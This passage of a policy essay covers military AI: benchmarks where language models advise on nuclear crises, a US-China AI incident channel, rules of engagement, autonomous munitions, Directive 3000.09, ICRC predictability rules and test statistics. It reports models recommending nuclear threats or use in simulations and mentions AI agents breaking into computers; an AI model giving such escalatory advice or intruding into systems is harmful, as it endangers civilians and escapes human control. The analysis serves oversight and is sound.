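In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates of nuclear use when they asked models separate multiple-choice questions. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. Each model answered every version five times. On escalation, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

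Both studies used GPT-5.2, so differences between models do not fully explain the gap. One reason is that each game contains many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions for the two sides together. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of all games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scoring, the deadlines and how each side responded to the other.

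The benchmark also measured how predictable the models were. All five answers to the same question agreed on escalation only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and not in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this may reflect real differences in strategy.

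Neither study can estimate the probability that AI would cause a real war. A real staff would use a model with its own instructions and data, and officers would question or ignore some of its advice. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison, though Jensen and colleagues cite a simulated US–China crisis in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. But people in a wargame do not face real destruction either, and wargames cannot reproduce the fear that Kennedy and Khrushchev felt.

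Simulations are more useful for finding conditions that change a model's behaviour. A government that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises might have thought it safely restrained. Payne's results are a good reason to add deadlines and accidents to such tests, even if one doubts the exact rates. The models in both studies are no longer the newest, so a military would have to repeat the tests on the version it planned to use.

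### Incident channels

Better tests may prevent some accidents, but governments also need a way to explain those that happen. After a summit in Washington, the White House announced on 25 September 2026 that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the two countries also established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November.

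The announcement gave no starting date for the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that it also left open which incidents would count and what information each side would share. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the two countries were establishing the channel so that either could promptly warn the other. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as proposed.

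Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describe different kinds of incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Triolo adds that each government would first need a domestic system that requires companies to report serious incidents.

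The exchange at the reef took seven seconds, too little time for a call between the two governments to stop it. A call could still influence what they did next, if someone answered. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The caller would also need to be believed. A government could support its claim of an accident by withdrawing nearby machines or sharing their records, but the records might reveal how its weapons work.

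Governments could also try to prevent such encounters. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled partly on a 1972 agreement that set rules for US and Soviet ships and aircraft at sea. Rules on how close unmanned boats may approach would stop the escalation at the reef early, without requiring either navy to disclose its software.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

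The most widely accepted limit is that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed this in November 2024. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, had made some version of this commitment by August 2026.

These statements rule out handing the launch decision to a machine, but software may still identify an incoming missile, estimate the enemy's intentions or draw up the options that a president sees. The statements also don't cover conventional weapons. If an unmanned submarine strayed towards another country's missile submarines, humans would make any nuclear decision that followed, but they might have to make it without knowing why the machine was there.

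## How orders and rules of engagement limit what a machine may do

Few international rules cover encounters between unmanned boats or submarines, so most of the limits on these machines come from their own side's commanders, who set them through orders, rules of engagement and software settings. These limits can't prevent every unforeseen action, but they can restrict where such actions happen and how much harm they do.

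### What rules of engagement contain

Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where, against whom and how soldiers may use force. They typically name the enemy forces that soldiers may attack on sight, explain how to respond to anyone else who seems threatening, and restrict certain weapons or places. They also reserve some decisions for senior officers, so a captain may be free to fire at a tank but need a general's approval to bomb a dam.

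In the United States, the president and the defence secretary approve standing rules of engagement and can add permissions for a particular operation. Commanders may make the rules stricter for their own units but must ask their superiors before loosening them. NATO's governing council approves the rules for NATO operations, though member states may set tighter limits for their own troops. Soldiers often carry a card summarising the rules.

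The law of war sets the outer limit. It forbids attacks on civilians, and attacks on military targets if the likely harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Rules of engagement must stay within the law and are often narrower. For example, the law might allow a force to strike an airfield across a border, but its government might forbid the strike for fear of widening the war.

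An order gives a unit its task, and the rules of engagement state what force the unit may use to carry it out. An order to hold a bridge does not permit soldiers to shoot everyone who walks onto it. Soldiers must refuse a clearly unlawful order, but a weapon's software will generally carry out such an order unless engineers have built in a check, such as a map of hospitals it must not strike.

### Hostile act, hostile intent and self-defence

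Soldiers may attack members of a declared enemy force because they belong to it. They normally have to wait for a hostile act or hostile intent before attacking anyone else. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the soldiers' country, its forces, or people and property they have orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. Either one permits soldiers to defend themselves with no more force than the danger requires. Under American rules, commanders have a duty as well as a right to defend their units. British soldiers rely on their country's criminal law, which lets anyone use reasonable force to defend themselves or others.

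Even experienced officers misjudge hostile intent. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet approached the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The ship did not fire, and the jet hit it with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking Iranian fighter, killing all 290 people aboard.

Software could help with part of this task. The *Vincennes*'s combat system recorded that the airliner was climbing, while crew members reported it was descending. A program can measure height, speed and direction more reliably than frightened people, and it can detect a radar that locks onto the ship.

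Rules for what these measurements mean are much harder to write. The patrol boats at the disputed reef had such rules, for instance that targeting radar means an attack is coming. A human captain might have wondered whether the boat turning towards him had a steering fault.

Training on past examples doesn't easily solve the problem, because each example needs a correct answer and a navy seldom learns what the other captain intended, especially after sinking his ship. Judging whether a man is surrendering or whether a warning shot would be enough raises similar difficulties. A current language model can discuss such questions sensibly but may not act on its own conclusions, as AISI's hacking exercise showed with Mythos 5.

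Governments also have to decide what a machine may defend. A sailor is allowed to shoot to save his own life, but the owner of an uncrewed boat may not want it to kill people just to save the boat.

### Limits a commander can set

Some limits require less judgement from the machine because the commander does most of the judging beforehand. The table gives invented orders for an armed drone.

| Limit | Example | How it can fail |
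|---|---|---|
| Area | Attack only inside this square. | A bus drives into the square after the last check. |
| Duration | Stop searching after 40 minutes. | The target appears a minute too late. |
| Target types | Attack only these two models of missile launcher. | The software mistakes a crane for a launcher. |
| Weapons-control status | Fire only at targets identified as hostile. | The identification is wrong. |
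| Abort conditions | Break off if people are near the target. | The people are under a roof. |
| Lost contact | Fly home after 30 seconds without a signal. | The enemy jams the radio to send the drone home. |

A limit on the area where a machine may operate is more effective when combined with a limit on duration. Suppose a scout finds no civilians in a square, and civilian vehicles enter it at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that at least one enters is about 15% over the next 20 minutes and about 95% over six hours. A commander who knows little about how the software treats civilian vehicles can therefore reduce the danger considerably by shortening the mission.

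In air defence, the weapons-control status sets when a crew may fire. Under "weapons free", the crew may fire at any aircraft it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at aircraft it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order. The choice between free and tight matters most for unidentified aircraft.

A target list can be wrong even if the machine follows it perfectly. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States hit a girls' school labelled as a military facility in reportedly outdated data, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV says the strike, in Minab, killed an estimated 120 children. Neither report establishes that AI chose the target.

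The hardest instruction to choose may be what a drone should do when it loses contact with its operator. Flying home is safer for bystanders, but it lets an enemy defeat the drone with a cheap jammer. A drone that continues its mission is harder to stop, including when the commander has learned that the order was a mistake. One compromise is to let the drone keep navigating and observing but forbid it to attack, though the enemy can still use the time until contact is restored.

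### A loitering munition over a valley

A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and then dives into it. The Israeli Harpy, which is decades old, can circle for up to nine hours. It compares the radar signals it detects with a stored library of enemy radars and attacks a match without human approval, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

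Suppose a commander sends a newer munition with a camera to spend 40 minutes searching a valley five kilometres long. Its target list contains two models of missile launcher. It must break off an attack if it detects more than two people within 60 metres of the target. The commander expects to find launchers in an orchard at the northern end.

The munition finds a launcher on a bridge at the southern end and attacks. It has stayed within every limit, and the commander decided to use force when he approved the area, the time and the list. But he may have needed the bridge for his own tanks that evening. If he had marked it as a no-fire area, the munition would have left the launcher alone or waited for it to move. A larger search area contains more places he might forget to mark.

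Suppose a munition that is allowed to attack only the targets on a list detects a pickup truck with a heavy machine gun speeding towards a friendly platoon. The truck is not on the list, so the munition does not attack it. A soldier in the same position could fire in defence of the platoon. If the radio works, the munition can send a picture to its operator, who may decide that the truck shows hostile intent and select it as a target, if the rules of engagement allow it. If the radio is jammed, nobody can make that decision in time, and soldiers may die because the munition is restricted to its list.

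The commander could add "armed vehicles that approach our troops fast" to the list. That would help the platoon, but it would also replace a judgement about hostile intent with a rule about speed and shape, and the next pickup might belong to an allied militia fleeing the enemy.

In the last situation, the munition finds a listed launcher parked beside a queue of 12 people at a bus stop. If the camera detects them, the munition breaks off and refers the decision to its operator, who must judge whether the likely civilian harm would be excessive. If he cannot answer, the munition does not attack, because 12 people exceed the commander's limit of two.

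A fixed number is a crude substitute for that judgement. An empty launcher might not justify any risk to civilians, while one about to fire at a crowded city might justify more risk than the limit allows. The two people the munition may disregard could be the launcher's crew or two children. If the 12 people are inside a bus where the camera cannot see them, the munition attacks despite the limit. An enemy who learns the number may also deliberately park launchers beside civilians, which the law forbids but some armies do.

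The commander can still make such mistakes less likely by choosing an empty valley and a short search. He can also keep the munition on the ground until he has a working link. These choices depend more on what he knows about the valley than on what the machine can work out.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot batteries that shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the invasion of Iraq had human crews, operating rules and identification equipment. Patriot's radar tracks aircraft and missiles, and its computer classifies what the radar detects. Crews can require a human to approve each launch or let the computer fire automatically.

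The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming at them and had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, and both men in the aircraft died.

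A British board of inquiry reported several causes in 2004. The computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad and had not been adapted to the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so it lacked a full link to its headquarters and the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited.

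The next day, a Patriot battery was tracking an American F-16 when the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery's radar. Nobody was hurt. The pilot had apparently treated the radar signal as a threat, much as the boats did at the reef.

A Patriot unit shot down an F/A-18 near Karbala on 2 April, killing the pilot. According to Paul Scharre, the unit saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, probably a false track caused by interference between radars. An officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready, meaning only to prepare for a launch. Because the system was in automatic mode, the order in effect authorised it to fire, and it did so without any further command.

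The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the Iraq war in a 2005 report. It criticised the identification equipment, the poor links between units and the degree of automation. The designers had expected heavy missile attacks, in which crews would have little time to intervene. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If the computer had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on one mission in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would have been false. The board recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions.

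The two shootdowns suggest different remedies. Requiring human approval might have saved the F/A-18, because somebody would have had to order the launch. It did not save the Tornado, whose attackers approved the shot because the computer had misclassified the aircraft. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members of Congress in September 2026 that an approval button alone "does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

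### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on weapons that choose their own targets. It replaced a 2012 version. Its central requirement is for designers to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define the appropriate level or require anyone to exercise that judgement just before the weapon fires. The commander who chose the valley, the 40 minutes and the two models of launcher could argue that he had already exercised his judgement by making those choices.

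The directive also requires testing to give enough confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. A munition that has lost contact with its operator cannot get that input, so it must end the attack.

One stated aim of the directive is to reduce unintended engagements, which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The definition includes unacceptable collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The attack on the bridge is a borderline case under this definition, because the commander intended to attack such launchers but may not have accepted the loss of the bridge.

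The directive lists decoys, jamming and unanticipated situations as possible causes of failure, so under its definition a weapon can fail even when its software has no fault. It calls for designers to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels", but states that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing.

Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Whether a weapon needs this approval depends partly on whether it is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only particular targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. Such a group can be one formation of tanks, but not every tank of a given model. The munition over the valley searches for models of launcher, so it is autonomous and would normally need the senior review.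 If the operator had instead selected three launchers he could see in the orchard, the same munition could qualify as semi-autonomous, provided it had no mode in which it chose its own targets.

Some defensive weapons are exempt from senior review. They include systems that target equipment to protect bases, crewed ships or unmanned vehicles, as long as an operator supervises them and can stop an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. The boats at the reef exchanged fire within seven seconds, so it is doubtful that anyone could have supervised them as the exemption requires.

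In urgent cases, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. It therefore excludes AI agents that break into computers and most planning software, even if the software proposes every target.

### The human in the loop

US Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each use of force, which is what "a human in the loop" usually means, and it does not contain that phrase. US officials nevertheless often say that their policy requires a human in the loop. In June 2026, a defence official told NOTUS that, according to the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

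Officers have also misunderstood US policy on autonomous weapons. A 2022 CSIS commentary quotes Col. Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, as saying in 2021 that existing policy required a human to authorise an engagement at some point. Gen. Mike Murray, who led the Army's modernisation command, described a similar limit for lethal attacks on people. The commentary says that no such requirement existed, and that the application Pelini thought was forbidden was allowed and exempt from senior review. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) reports that the 2023 rewrite of the policy clarified the review process and added ethical principles, but still did not forbid the development or use of autonomous weapons.

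Officials may be accurately describing how the armed forces use most of their weapons today. But a practice is easier to change than a written requirement. The misunderstanding can also do harm, because the public may believe in a safeguard that does not exist, and engineers may avoid building defences that are permitted.

### Changes in 2026

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, and called for a review every year after that. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable.

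The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct them as needed. A commander could meet that definition by watching a swarm and recalling it after its first mistake. The memorandum neither repeats the directive's standard of human judgement nor tells the Pentagon to drop it. It also requires safeguards to stop companies from disabling or altering military AI without government approval. These protect a commander from companies changing his software without his knowledge, but a supplier that finds a dangerous fault would need permission to fix it.

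A week after the memorandum was signed, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth, warning that a rapid update could endanger American and allied troops. He asked what would offset the risks if the update shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability, but thought Congress could usefully write a requirement for human judgement into law. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for a more limited update to the definitions, since people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

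No updated directive appears to have been published by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Military Times was still citing the 2023 text in mid-September.

In April 2026 the military approved a revised doctrine on how the joint force selects targets, but did not announce it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and its report, carried by NDTV, quotes a new chapter on the future. The chapter describes current systems as human-in-the-loop, with a human initiating actions, and predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says the speed of war and enemies' own advances may require "completely autonomous systems".

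At present, an attack normally doesn't happen unless an operator acts, but if a machine could initiate attacks while a human only monitored it, an attack would go ahead unless the operator intervened. A tired or distracted operator would then be much more dangerous, and so would a jammed link, unless the machine had orders to stop when it lost contact.

But the chapter is a forecast and does not authorise any particular weapon. The same doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for following the law and the rules of engagement. When Bloomberg asked about the document, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but did not say which decisions are critical.

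The Pentagon's AI guidelines offer limited reassurance because projects do not always follow them. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment. The ten are a small share of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and some were at an early stage. Still, monitoring matters because a commander who sets limits on a machine needs to know if it starts to exceed them.

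Congress may add limits too. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military plans attacks with AI, but it does not define that phrase either. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and it is uncertain whether Congress will pass the Senate's rules.

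### Britain and France

Britain's policy resembles the American one in substance. In 2022 its Ministry of Defence said it would be unacceptable for AI-enabled weapons to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In some cases this means that a person supervises the weapon as it operates, but in others, such as defending a ship against very fast missiles, a person may only set the limits beforehand. Like "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase allows a commander to decide in advance. The ministry also said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, though what this rules out depends on how it defines "fully".

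France sets a clearer limit. In 2021 its defence ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined as systems able to change their own rules of operation and attack outside the framework their commanders had set. It accepted further work on partly autonomous weapons that stay within such a framework under human command. France might accept the munition over the valley under strict conditions, since it cannot change its own list or area. A munition that added the armed pickup to its list by itself would be much closer to what France rejects.

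The American directive has no equivalent ban. It would require senior officials to review such a munition and consider whether it could stay within its commander's intentions.

Diplomacy only partly reflected these differences. At a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Israel and Russia were opposed, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The conference agreed to spend two more years on proposals, which may be optional. Press accounts conflict on France's position. According to Banner and Backbone's newsletter summary, *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*, the Guardian listed France and Britain among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, while NPR listed France among those calling for a strict timetable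 for binding rules.

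## How predictable a weapon must be

Governments accept that the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons, though they disagree about new rules. That law does not state how predictable a weapon must be, but its rules on attacks depend on what the attacker expects to happen. A commander who cannot roughly foresee what a weapon will do therefore cannot follow those rules.

Many of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which arises from the general practice of states.

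### What an attacker has to foresee

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A soldier with a rocket launcher can apply this test to the vehicle in front of him, but a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to apply it beforehand to everything that might trigger a strike.

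*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, sets out what this involves. The commander does not need to know which launcher the munition over the valley will hit, but he does need to know what else might trigger it, anywhere in the search area and at any time during its 40 minutes. If he has no idea whether the software could mistake a crane for a launcher, the attack is indiscriminate, even if the munition hits a launcher.

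He must also be able to expect that the targets will still be lawful when the weapon strikes. Tanks, military radars and warships are military objectives by nature, and that status seldom changes within an hour. A civilian bus that takes soldiers to the front is a military objective only while the army uses it that way, and it may be carrying schoolchildren by the time the weapon reaches it. The status of people changes fastest, because a soldier who is a lawful target one moment may be wounded or surrendering the next. Governments also disagree about what a white flag means. The ICRC notes that the United States and Canada read it as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium read it as surrender.

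Proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, requires an attacker to forecast both the harm and the concrete and direct military advantage. Neither forecast has to be exact. The forecast of harm includes indirect effects that the attacker could reasonably foresee, such as deaths in a hospital that loses its electricity.

An autonomous weapon complicates both forecasts, because the harm and the advantage depend on where it strikes. The figures below are invented.

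| Where the munition may find a launcher | Chance | Civilians the strike would probably kill |
|---|---|---|
| In the orchard | 90% | 0 |
| Beside a farmhouse | 8% | 1 |
| Beside a school | 2% | 30 |

The average is 0.68 deaths, which a commander might accept to destroy an important launcher. But a strike beside the school would probably be excessive if he considered it alone. The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack that begins when somebody activates the weapon, and it wants every foreseeable strike to be lawful. On that view, the commander has to keep the school out of the search area even though the munition would rarely go there.

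The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about what counts as one attack. Several governments, including those of the United States and Britain, assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this where the strikes belong together. For example, if a force sends munitions against several radars to break up an air-defence system, the commander can judge the value of each strike by what it contributes to that result.

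The third rule requires precautions. An attacker must do everything feasible to check that targets are military, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. The commander therefore has to predict how the situation might change after launch and whether he could still respond.

According to the ICRC, an automatic cut-off, such as the limit of two people near the target, helps but does not satisfy this duty by itself. The commander also cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying that the weapon acts too fast for anyone to stop it. If a missile steered by an operator could do the same job with less danger to civilians, he may have to use the missile.

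None of the rules requires certainty, so an officer who made a reasonable forecast from the available information has obeyed the law even if a bus then drives into the target area. Reasonable forecasts are fairly easy to make for most autonomous weapons now in use. The ICRC finds that armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always under the supervision of a person who can intervene. It is more worried about swarms, wider ranges of targets and weapons that search for targets over large areas.

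### The Red Cross proposal

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those that are unpredictable. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that an ICRC official stressed that the organisation did not want to ban all autonomous weapons. Those not banned would face limits on targets, area, duration and the number of strikes.

The ICRC calls a weapon unpredictable if its user cannot "understand, predict and explain" how it functions and what effects it will have. The unpredictability may come from the weapon's design or from how someone uses it, so the same munition could be acceptable over an empty sea and forbidden over a city. The standard is a "reasonable degree of certainty" about the effects.

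The law of war already prohibits weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited. The ICRC argues that using a weapon with unforeseeable responses amounts to firing without knowing what it will hit, which would already be illegal. It still wants an express ban because states draw different conclusions from the general rule. An express ban would tell engineers what they may build before they spend years on development.

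The history of other weapons supports early action. States restricted landmines in 1980 and again in 1996, and most then decided the restrictions were not enough and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. By then armies had laid them in many countries, and some major powers still refuse to give them up. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had fielded them, and the ICRC counts that ban among the most successful. But armies had little to lose by giving up blinding lasers, whereas many armies already own autonomous weapons and want better ones.

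Opponents of a ban can answer that ordinary weapons and soldiers are unpredictable too. Shells scatter, fuses fail, and frightened people misjudge what they see, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. The law allows both artillery and soldiers, and whether a particular attack is lawful depends on its likely effects. A machine whose error rate is known from testing may be more predictable than a tired 19-year-old soldier. If the machine makes fewer mistakes than the soldiers it replaces, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

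The United States raised a legal version of this objection in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Its delegate said it could accept the ideas of anticipating and limiting a weapon's effects, but not a new prohibition on what existing prohibitions already covered. Russia complained that nobody had defined terms such as "predictability" and "explainability" or shown how they would work in practice.

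Artillery errors are easier to plan around than a classifier's errors. A gunner does not know where the next shell will land, but he may know that half fall within 50 metres of the aim point and nearly all within 200, so he can aim at least 200 metres away from a village. If a weapon's classifier mistakes a school bus for a launcher, the weapon may strike anywhere in its search area. Soldiers' mistakes are also harder to measure than the spread of shells, but copies of the same software may all make the same mistake and attack the same kind of bus.

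The two sides disagree less than their slogans do, since the ICRC asks only for reasonable certainty and its opponents accept that the likely effects must be lawful. One remaining dispute is whether a user must be able to explain a weapon's behaviour as well as predict it. Wood's comparison with military dogs counts against requiring an explanation, at least in familiar conditions.

How many weapons a ban should cover is also disputed. The ICRC lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" among those likely to be unpredictable, along with some swarms. But its detailed argument is mainly about software that changes after launch. The case for banning a weapon is much weaker if it uses an image classifier with fixed parameters over empty desert. On swarms, the ICRC accepts that engineers might predict behaviour as a set of probabilities but doubts that a commander could then anticipate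 the effects well enough. Gunners have long worked with probabilities, so this objection is convincing only if nobody has measured the swarm's probabilities in battle-like conditions.

### Legal reviews and changing software

Governments are supposed to settle many of these questions before a weapon reaches a commander. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers examine the design, the test results and the intended targets. They judge the weapon by its normal or expected use and don't have to consider every possible misuse. They may approve it with conditions, such as requiring the navy to use it only far from shipping lanes.

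Article 36 does not prescribe a review method or require states to publish their results, and no international body checks the reviews. Outsiders therefore find it hard to tell how strict a country's reviews are. The United States is not bound by Article 36 but conducts its own reviews, which Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons.

A reviewer can examine a rifle once because the army will use the same design for decades, but a weapon's software may change every month. The ICRC holds that a state must repeat the review whenever a change alters how the weapon functions or affects its results. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, would similarly call for a new review when a change has a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its anticipated effects.

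Somebody then has to decide which changes are significant. This is harder with a trained system than with a programmed one, where an engineer can often show that a correction to the fuel gauge does not touch the targeting code. Retraining a classifier to stop it mistaking cranes for launchers may also change how it labels buses, and engineers have to test it to find out. A state that skips the tests because the change looks small may never learn that it was significant.

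A weapon that learns during an attack would need a new review in mid-flight, which is impossible. The UN draft therefore asks states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention. This would stop a munition that targets launchers from adding armed pickups to its target list. But depending on how states read "mission parameters", it might still allow the software to learn new criteria for recognising a launcher without changing the list.

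A review can also go out of date without any change to the software if an army uses the weapon in conditions its designers did not expect, as happened with Patriot in Iraq.

### How many tests are enough

A reviewer can estimate how often a munition makes errors by testing it, for example by flying it repeatedly over a test range and counting the flights with an unintended engagement. If each flight independently has probability *p* of such an error, the chance of *n* flights without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

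To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, the reviewer needs so many clean flights that a munition with that rate would complete them all only 5% of the time:

- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small

Showing that a munition makes fewer than one unintended engagement per 1,000 flights therefore takes about 3,000 flights without an error. A thousand are not enough, because a munition that averages one error per 1,000 flights has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 without any. If one error occurs during the test, the reviewer needs about 4,740 flights in total to support the same claim. A standard ten times stricter requires ten times as many flights.

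The 95% describes how the test performs, not the probability that the weapon is safe. A munition with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 would still pass about one such test in 20. An army that launched 5,000 such munitions should expect about five unintended engagements. The law sets no maximum error rate, so it does not settle whether that is acceptable.

A weapon's error rate also depends on whether the reviewer counts each object or each flight as a trial. Suppose the classifier mislabels one object in 1,000 as a target, and the munition examines 200 objects on each flight. The manufacturer could accurately advertise 99.9% accuracy, but if the errors are independent, about 18% of flights will include at least one error.

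The result applies only to conditions like those in the test. If 2,900 of the 3,000 flights took place over dry ground in daylight and 100 over snow, the snow flights alone show only that the error rate over snow is below about 3%. If no flights took place in fog, the test provides no direct evidence about fog. A reviewer who wanted the same assurance for four kinds of terrain in three kinds of weather, by day and by night, would need about 72,000 clean flights, or 3,000 for each of the 24 combinations. Repeating one easy scene 3,000 times would not provide independent evidence about other scenes.

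Simulations make large numbers of trials affordable, but the resulting error rate is that of the simulated munition. In the UN talks, Australia wanted the text to specify "realistic" simulations so that users could have confidence in the system, according to a UN transcript. Testers can check a simulator against a smaller number of real flights, though they may miss errors that occur only in conditions those flights did not include.

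An enemy who looks for rare faults undermines the calculation more seriously. Suppose a certain pattern of paint makes the munition attack the wrong vehicle, and the pattern turns up by chance on one flight in 100,000. A test of 3,000 flights would miss it 97% of the time, but an enemy who knows the pattern can paint it wherever he likes. Testers can hire people to look for such tricks, but even if a team finds none in a month, an enemy might still find one in a year.

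Each software update restarts the count of test flights. A range that manages 50 flights a day needs 60 days to complete 3,000, so if the supplier sends new software every 30 days, no version completes the test. Each version gets at most 1,500 flights, enough to show an error rate below about one in 500. Earlier flights still provide some evidence when an update is small and engineers can show that it does not affect targeting. But an army will often have to choose between rapid updates and strong evidence about rare errors.

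Test evidence is more useful when commanders use a weapon in conditions close to those of the test. If a munition passed its tests over dry ground in daylight, its use is much easier to justify in a dry, empty valley at noon than in a snowy town at dusk. The limits on area, time and targets therefore help determine whether a test result applies to a particular attack.

### The UN talks

For more than a decade, states have met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss whether to turn such limits into a treaty. The 1980 convention has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026 the convention's group of experts, led by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted "elements" of a possible agreement without deciding whether it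 would be binding.

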